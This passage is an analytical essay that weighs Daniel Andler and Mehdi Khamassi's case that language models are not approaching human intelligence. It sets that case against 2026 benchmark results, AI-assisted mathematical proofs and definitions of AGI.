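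Andler and Khamassi meet part of this demand. They say that LLMs lack separate modules for choosing actions, goals and rules, and that a machine needs a learned model of the effects of its actions. Researchers can test whether a system without these things reasons worse. But that argument doesn't depend on LLMs being probabilistic, since a system with all the right modules could still choose at random between two options. Hussain and colleagues also exempt substantive theoretical objections from their criticism, so it doesn't rule out an argument like Andler's about situations. But they consider the view that cognition is human by definition logically valid but unhelpfully restrictive, because the study of animal minds advanced when researchers stopped reserving such concepts for people.

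The practical warning still holds, because a model that selects the lethal action once in a thousand times is unfit to make that decision alone, whether or not it reasons in the other 999 cases.

### Tasks unlike the training examples

Andler and Khamassi think the most important weakness of LLMs is another one, which has received too little attention. They write that an LLM cannot manage a task that is too different from any large enough set of examples in its training data, either because the task belongs to no known type or because its type is too rare on the internet. They credit the argument to the AI researcher François Chollet, who made it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019.

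The argument needs a measure of distance that does not depend on whether the model succeeds. Otherwise one could label a task near or distant after seeing whether the model solved it. Shojaee and colleagues, for example, suggested that models did badly on the river puzzle because larger versions are scarce on the web. Yet Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle a hundred pairs, and solutions for that many are unlikely to be common on the web.

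Chollet responded by designing tests that people can manage but that differ from anything a model is likely to have encountered. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in an unfamiliar, game-like environment without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and reported, in *ARC-AGI-3*, that people could solve all the environments while the leading models scored under 1%. This result closely matched Andler and Khamassi's claim.

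By November the results had changed. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the 100% score. Mowshowitz also reports, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. The standard scores are the fairer comparison with March, because some of the credit for the adapted score may belong to the people who designed that setup.

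A rise from under 1% to between 70% and 79% in eight months is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs cannot do unfamiliar tasks. Defenders of the claim could reply that once a test is public, developers can train models on similar tasks, which brings the test closer to the training data. That may account for some of the improvement. But defenders who reply this way accept that the limit on what LLMs can do changes, and Andler and Khamassi would then have to argue that there will always be important tasks for which nobody can supply examples. On the standard scores, models also still perform below the level people could reach in March.

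### New proofs and the talk of a plateau

Andler and Khamassi's remaining objection is that if reasoning models only imitate the reasoning in their training data, they are no evidence that AI can discover new principles, and a breakthrough may not be close. They add that some critics believe LLMs have reached a plateau. In their chapter, "AI" usually means the research programme rather than the systems it produces, so the doubt is mainly about whether researchers will find new methods. But it rests on the premise that the systems only imitate, which recent mathematics tests.

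On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*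 (November 2026).

People seem to have had a smaller part in the second result. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had posed decades earlier. A Hilbert space is a generalisation of ordinary space that can have infinitely many dimensions, and an operator is a rule that moves its points. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The paper gives an operator for which no such subspace exists. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras in December 2026, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof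 checkers.

These proofs refute the premise that models only imitate reasoning they have already seen. A model may have learned its techniques from human papers, as students do, but no paper contained either proof, and a text that merely sounded like mathematics would have failed the checks. The proofs also make it hard to maintain that LLMs had plateaued by autumn 2025, at least in mathematics. Critics can still doubt that researchers will find a new principle for building AI, but the systems went much further without one than the talk of a plateau suggested.

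A narrower version of the objection about weaknesses still holds. Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so a model can fail many times and still produce a correct result. Nothing comparable checks a model's advice about a patient or its choice between two dangerous actions. The proofs also don't show how faithfully models report their own reasoning, because a computer can verify an argument without any information about how it was found.

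## Whether language models narrow the gap with human intelligence

At the end of 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published an essay called "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president of Google Research, and Norvig is a former director of research at Google and co-author of the field's best-known textbook. They argued that AGI needs no sudden breakthrough because generality comes in degrees. In their view, the leading language models were already somewhat general and would become more so with steady improvement. Andler and Khamassi consider the essay excellent, but also a plea for the industry the two men come from, and use it to ask what AI is supposed to be getting closer to.

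### Three definitions of AGI

Andler and Khamassi take their first definition, D1, from the essay. A system has AGI in this sense if it can competently do any task that meets four conditions:

- it is an "information task";
- humans can do it;
- people can pose it and answer it in natural language;
- there is a way to quantify how good the answer is.

A question about income tax meets all four conditions. The problem of getting a piano round the bend in a staircase does not, because the solution has to be a physical movement. Andler gave Renaissance Numérique the example of deciding whether to invite an elderly aunt to a family party. This fails only the last condition, because a model can discuss the question at length but the quality of its advice can't be scored.

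D2 requires a system to do everything human intelligence can do, including playing the piano and giving advice about an aunt. D3 requires it to be like human intelligence, as the founders of AI wanted their synthetic copy to be. A system that met D3 would have every human capacity and so would meet D2, and a system that met D2 could do all the tasks in D1. But a system might pass every measurable test, which would satisfy D1, and still give hopeless advice about the aunt. It might also match people at everything and fall short of D3 because it has no inner life. Andler and Khamassi admit that none of the definitions is entirely clear, since there is no agreed account of human intelligence and even D1 depends on what humans can do.

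Agüera y Arcas and Norvig defend only D1. Many people who predict AGI mean D2, a system that could replace humans except perhaps in matters of feeling and imagination. Andler's separate argument against this is that no substitute is perfect. He told Renaissance Numérique that designers cannot foresee every contingency, so a substitute will always fail in some cases, and that automatic landing systems will therefore not replace the captain. He calls this an empirical lesson. But D2 does not require perfection, because human substitutes are imperfect too, including a newly promoted captain who replaces a retired one.

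### From situations to incommensurability

Andler's main argument does not depend on how often substitutes fail. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human intelligence shows itself in how people deal with situations.
2. AI systems do not encounter situations; they only solve problems that people put to them.
3. Therefore, however well AI systems solve problems, they come no nearer to human intelligence.

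Andler and Khamassi write that Andler, speaking only for himself, "believes he can deduce" from the importance of behaviour outside D1 that the two intelligences are incommensurable. Elsewhere they say that research on autonomous robots is likely to bring AI closer to AGI, though one of them finds it implausible that AI will ever get there. They do not say which one, but it is presumably Andler.

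In his own summary of *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, Andler says more or less that AI remains far from human intelligence. This is odd if the two have no common scale, since distance needs a scale as much as progress does. He is more careful in the book. Ait Kaikai's (2025) review in *Romanica Olomucensia* quotes him as saying that the question of how the two compare makes no sense, or is at least badly posed. He still allows comparisons between types of problem, some of which only people can solve and others only machines. The lack of a common scale therefore rules out an overall ranking, but we can still say that a model is better than people at chess.

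Ait Kaikai also quotes an interim conclusion in which Andler divides human intelligence into two large compartments, one for solving problems in the strict sense and one for other mental tasks, which may have nothing in common except that they are not problems. Ait Kaikai finds this inconclusive because Andler still has to look for a definition of intelligence. The division also creates a difficulty for Andler's argument, because if solving problems is part of human intelligence, a machine that gets better at it matches more of human intelligence than before, even if it never matches the rest. To avoid this conclusion, Andler needs a stronger premise, that solving a problem counts as intelligent in the human sense only when it helps someone deal with a situation. He does regard problems as a means to that end. But people also admire someone who solves a chess problem for its own sake, and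 they call the solver intelligent without asking what situation the solution helped with.

### Agents that choose their own sub-goals

The claim that language models only solve problems people give them was easier to accept when ChatGPT answered one question at a time. Developers now also build agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions, often under a language model's control. Andler and Khamassi deal with such cases by separating original autonomy, setting one's own ends, from derived autonomy, choosing the means to ends that someone else has set. An "autonomous" submarine sent to recover an object from a wreck works out its own route and movements, but its operator decided to send it and told it what to fetch. Similarly, a chess-playing robot cannot decide to watch others play instead of playing itself.

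They acknowledge that machines can now have considerable derived autonomy. A robot whose final goal is to become unbeatable at chess can decide to recharge its battery, then practise handling the pieces, and only then play. Researchers have found that difficult tasks require this sort of freedom. Suppose the exit from a large maze lies to the north, but the only way there first leads a long way south. If the designers reward robots for getting closer to the exit, they penalise the ones on the right path. The remedy is to add a bonus for trying routes that no robot has tried. LeCun has proposed something similar for AI in general, with one part of the training measure encouraging exploration and another success at the task.

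All these goals still come from one that a person chose. But Andler's premise is about problems, and he told Renaissance Numérique that world poverty is not one, because it is not a precise question with a clear-cut solution. By this standard, people often give agents something that is not yet a problem. Suppose a charity's director asks an agent to find out why donations have fallen. The agent compares the months, sees that the fall began when the charity changed its payment page, tries the page on an old phone and finds that the button does not appear. The agent has gone from a vague worry to a precise question that nobody had asked, whether the button worked, and this is the step Andler says AI cannot initiate.

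Andler could correctly answer that the director's worry started the work, but the agent then decided what was relevant, and Andler had counted that as the intelligent part. His premise holds only in the narrower form that people set the ultimate ends.

Setting ultimate ends is probably not what distinguishes human intelligence. Andler and Khamassi themselves describe very obedient people who pursue the goals their parents and teachers gave them, and who can become superb "machines" for solving abstract problems. They say such people have limited autonomy, but these people still live through situations, such as falling ill, falling in love and getting caught in the rain. A lack of original autonomy therefore cannot be what keeps machines from living through situations.

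The remaining difference is that a person has something at stake. Andler told Renaissance Numérique that people develop intelligence to preserve a body they are afraid of losing. The title of his April 2025 interview with the magazine *Sciences humaines* calls lived experience the ultimate boundary between humans and machines. Lived experience marks the boundary better than autonomy does, because an agent can choose its own sub-goals without having anything at stake. But the argument then depends on whether machines are conscious, which Andler thinks nobody can settle. If he is right, he can doubt that language models encounter situations, but he cannot be as sure that they don't as his premise requires.

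### Whether professional work resists measurement

Andler and Khamassi also question what benchmarks show about work. They quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less likely it is to resemble the complex, context-dependent work that professionals do. A model can pass a bar exam, for instance, without being able to do a lawyer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI researchers consistently overestimate the technology's real-world effect.

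In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure something closer to professional work. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. Models were by then doing very well on professional exams, so the low score supported Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

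The best score thus rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, so a low score on realistic work in 2025 reflected the models of that year rather than a lasting limit. The index also shows that people can measure professional work if they compare whole pieces of work instead of checking answers against a key. Andler told Renaissance Numérique that an AI system's solution is simply right or wrong, with nothing left to discuss, unlike the way a person handles a situation. But AI systems now produce designs, and people can discuss at length whether one design is as good as another.

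Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds. The best model fell short of the professional in nearly 59% of cases. Freelance projects are also easier to measure than most jobs, because the client has already decided what to order and the worker can deliver it remotely. An architect who persuades a couple that they need a smaller house has done something valuable that no such project would include. Even if a model scored 100%, we would not know how much firms would change, which was the point of Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about real-world effects. Andler can go further than they do, because he regards professional practice as only one part of human intelligence.

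### What could count against the thesis

In *Daniel Andler, Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, a review of the book, Boisseau (2024) reports that Andler thinks it conceptually impossible for a machine to face a situation. On that view, no test result could refute him, because every test consists of tasks somebody has set, and whatever a system does in one will count as solving problems rather than facing a situation. The same is true of a student in an exam, but we also meet students outside exams. By the same reasoning, the failures of AI systems do not support him either.

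He treats common sense in a similar way. He told Forestier that the term covers both a stock of facts about the world and a knack for approaching situations. He thinks an AI system could conceivably acquire the facts but not the knack. If models stopped blundering about everyday life, he could say that they had merely completed the stock of facts.

Andler and Khamassi come closer to offering a test. They note that people also find new problems, as scientists and artists do, and imagine a benchmark on which a system would have to ask new questions and justify their relevance and originality. They admit that it is not obvious how to build one. Generating questions at random and searching existing texts for duplicates would not work, because there are far too many possible strings of words. A system that did well on such a benchmark would count against the claim that AI cannot formulate problems.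 Andler could object that the examiners had asked for the questions. That objection would be harder to make if a system working on something else raised a question that nobody had requested and that specialists then took up. The proofs of 2026 do not meet this standard, because mathematicians had posed both problems long before.

An artificial organism would be the hardest case for Andler. He holds that all biological beings find themselves in situations, and he predicted to Bacaro that artificial life and AI would merge within thirty years. He was more sceptical with Forestier, saying that the distance between real and artificial biology is infinite and that some results suggest silicon-based life is impossible. But if engineers built something that had to keep itself going and could die, Andler would have to say whether it encountered situations. If he said yes, the boundary would run between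 living and lifeless things, and some machines could cross it. If he said no merely because people had made it, his thesis would be true by definition and would tell us little about what AI can become.

### A strange intelligence

Andler denies that AI is approaching human intelligence, but he and Khamassi think that systems far more powerful than today's, which they call *surpuissant* (super-powerful), could exist within years or decades. They call these systems "strange" because AI's present trajectory might lead to them without passing through a human stage. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also expect today's models to look like ancestors one day, but Andler and Khamassi read them as assuming that the descendants will resemble us.

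We would recognise a strange intelligence because it would supply correct information or solutions that we could not have found ourselves, and we would be unable to imagine how it had obtained them. Andler and Khamassi compare our likely reaction to people's astonishment at octopuses and migrating birds. They add that such an intelligence might supply information or solutions without being asked. This is hard to reconcile with Andler's premise, because a system that does so is no longer confined to the problems people give it.

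Andler gave Forestier an example of where such power could lead. A system might study the supply of drinking water in an African country and propose a complete public policy. If such systems produced enough policies that people judged good, rightly or wrongly, governments might blindly trust them with whole areas of public life, perhaps even nuclear deterrence. Political debate would then become impossible. A system could pose this danger without having a body, a stake or any lived experience. The right water policy, like world poverty, is not a clear-cut question, so Andler seems to accept here that AI could handle matters he does not count as problems, or at least handle them well enough to convince people.

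Huang, who largely agrees with the book, asks whether AI might be a different kind of intelligence that surpasses ours in some respects. According to Ait Kaikai, Andler had raised this possibility himself in 2023, writing that a superintelligence might skip the human stage and that researchers might, "against all likelihood", have a revolutionary idea for an AI profoundly different from what we know. By 2025, he and Khamassi no longer thought such an idea was necessary.

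Boisseau, Ait Kaikai and Huang do not dispute the claim in *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine* that a machine cannot face a situation, although the rest of the argument depends on it. The book's reviewers have mostly objected to other things. Tremblay (2023), in the *Revue des sciences de l'éducation*, warns that it is dense enough to lose some readers in education, though worth the effort. Ait Kaikai regrets that Andler does not discuss inclusion, and asks whether AI will widen the divide between countries that can invest huge sums in it and those that cannot. Boisseau praises the book's history of AI as the fullest in French and raises no objection.

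### Whether Andler's position has moved

On 8 June 2023, a few weeks after the book appeared, the weekly *L'Obs* published Andler's article "Jamais l'IA ne reproduira l'intelligence humaine" (AI will never reproduce human intelligence). A week later he published another in the online journal *AOC*, with a title that alters the French name of *Much Ado About Nothing* to mean that the noise about ChatGPT is about a great deal. Together, the titles fairly summarise his position that language models are a major event but not a step towards a human mind. Editors often choose headlines, however, so the wording may not be his.

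Andler kept the distinction between problems and situations in his 2024 interviews. That November, he also told Renaissance Numérique that the belief in superintelligence comes from science fiction, and that people find it plausible because they have been reading about it for a century. Similarly, one title from 2025 calls AI stunning but far from intelligent, and another refers to lived experience. Huang cites a February 2026 interview in a Taiwanese magazine whose headline refers to an eternal distance between AI and humanity.

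His expectations about the power of AI have changed more. He told Bacaro that he did not expect people to think about AI fundamentally differently in five or ten years. He foresaw a period of consolidation, when engineers would build better systems and everyone would learn to use them safely, as drivers had learned to handle cars. In their October 2025 chapter, he and Khamassi wrote that the current acceleration could produce an undeniable qualitative change. Some of this shift may be due to Khamassi. The new forecast is also compatible with everything Andler had said about human intelligence, so he could adopt it without changing his thesis.

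Andler seems most likely to argue next about the idea of continuity. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig rely on this idea when they say that a system which is general to some degree need only become more so. The programme of a 2025 conference at the Collège de France lists a talk by Andler on whether AGI is a mirage. In the title of a chapter he has written for the volume *Formes de l'intelligence*, he asks whether AGI is a mirage or an "illusion of continuity". When he updated his CV in December 2025, he expected the chapter to appear in the autumn of 2026, around the same time as the revised edition of his book, so he had planned both before that year's results on freelance work and in mathematics.
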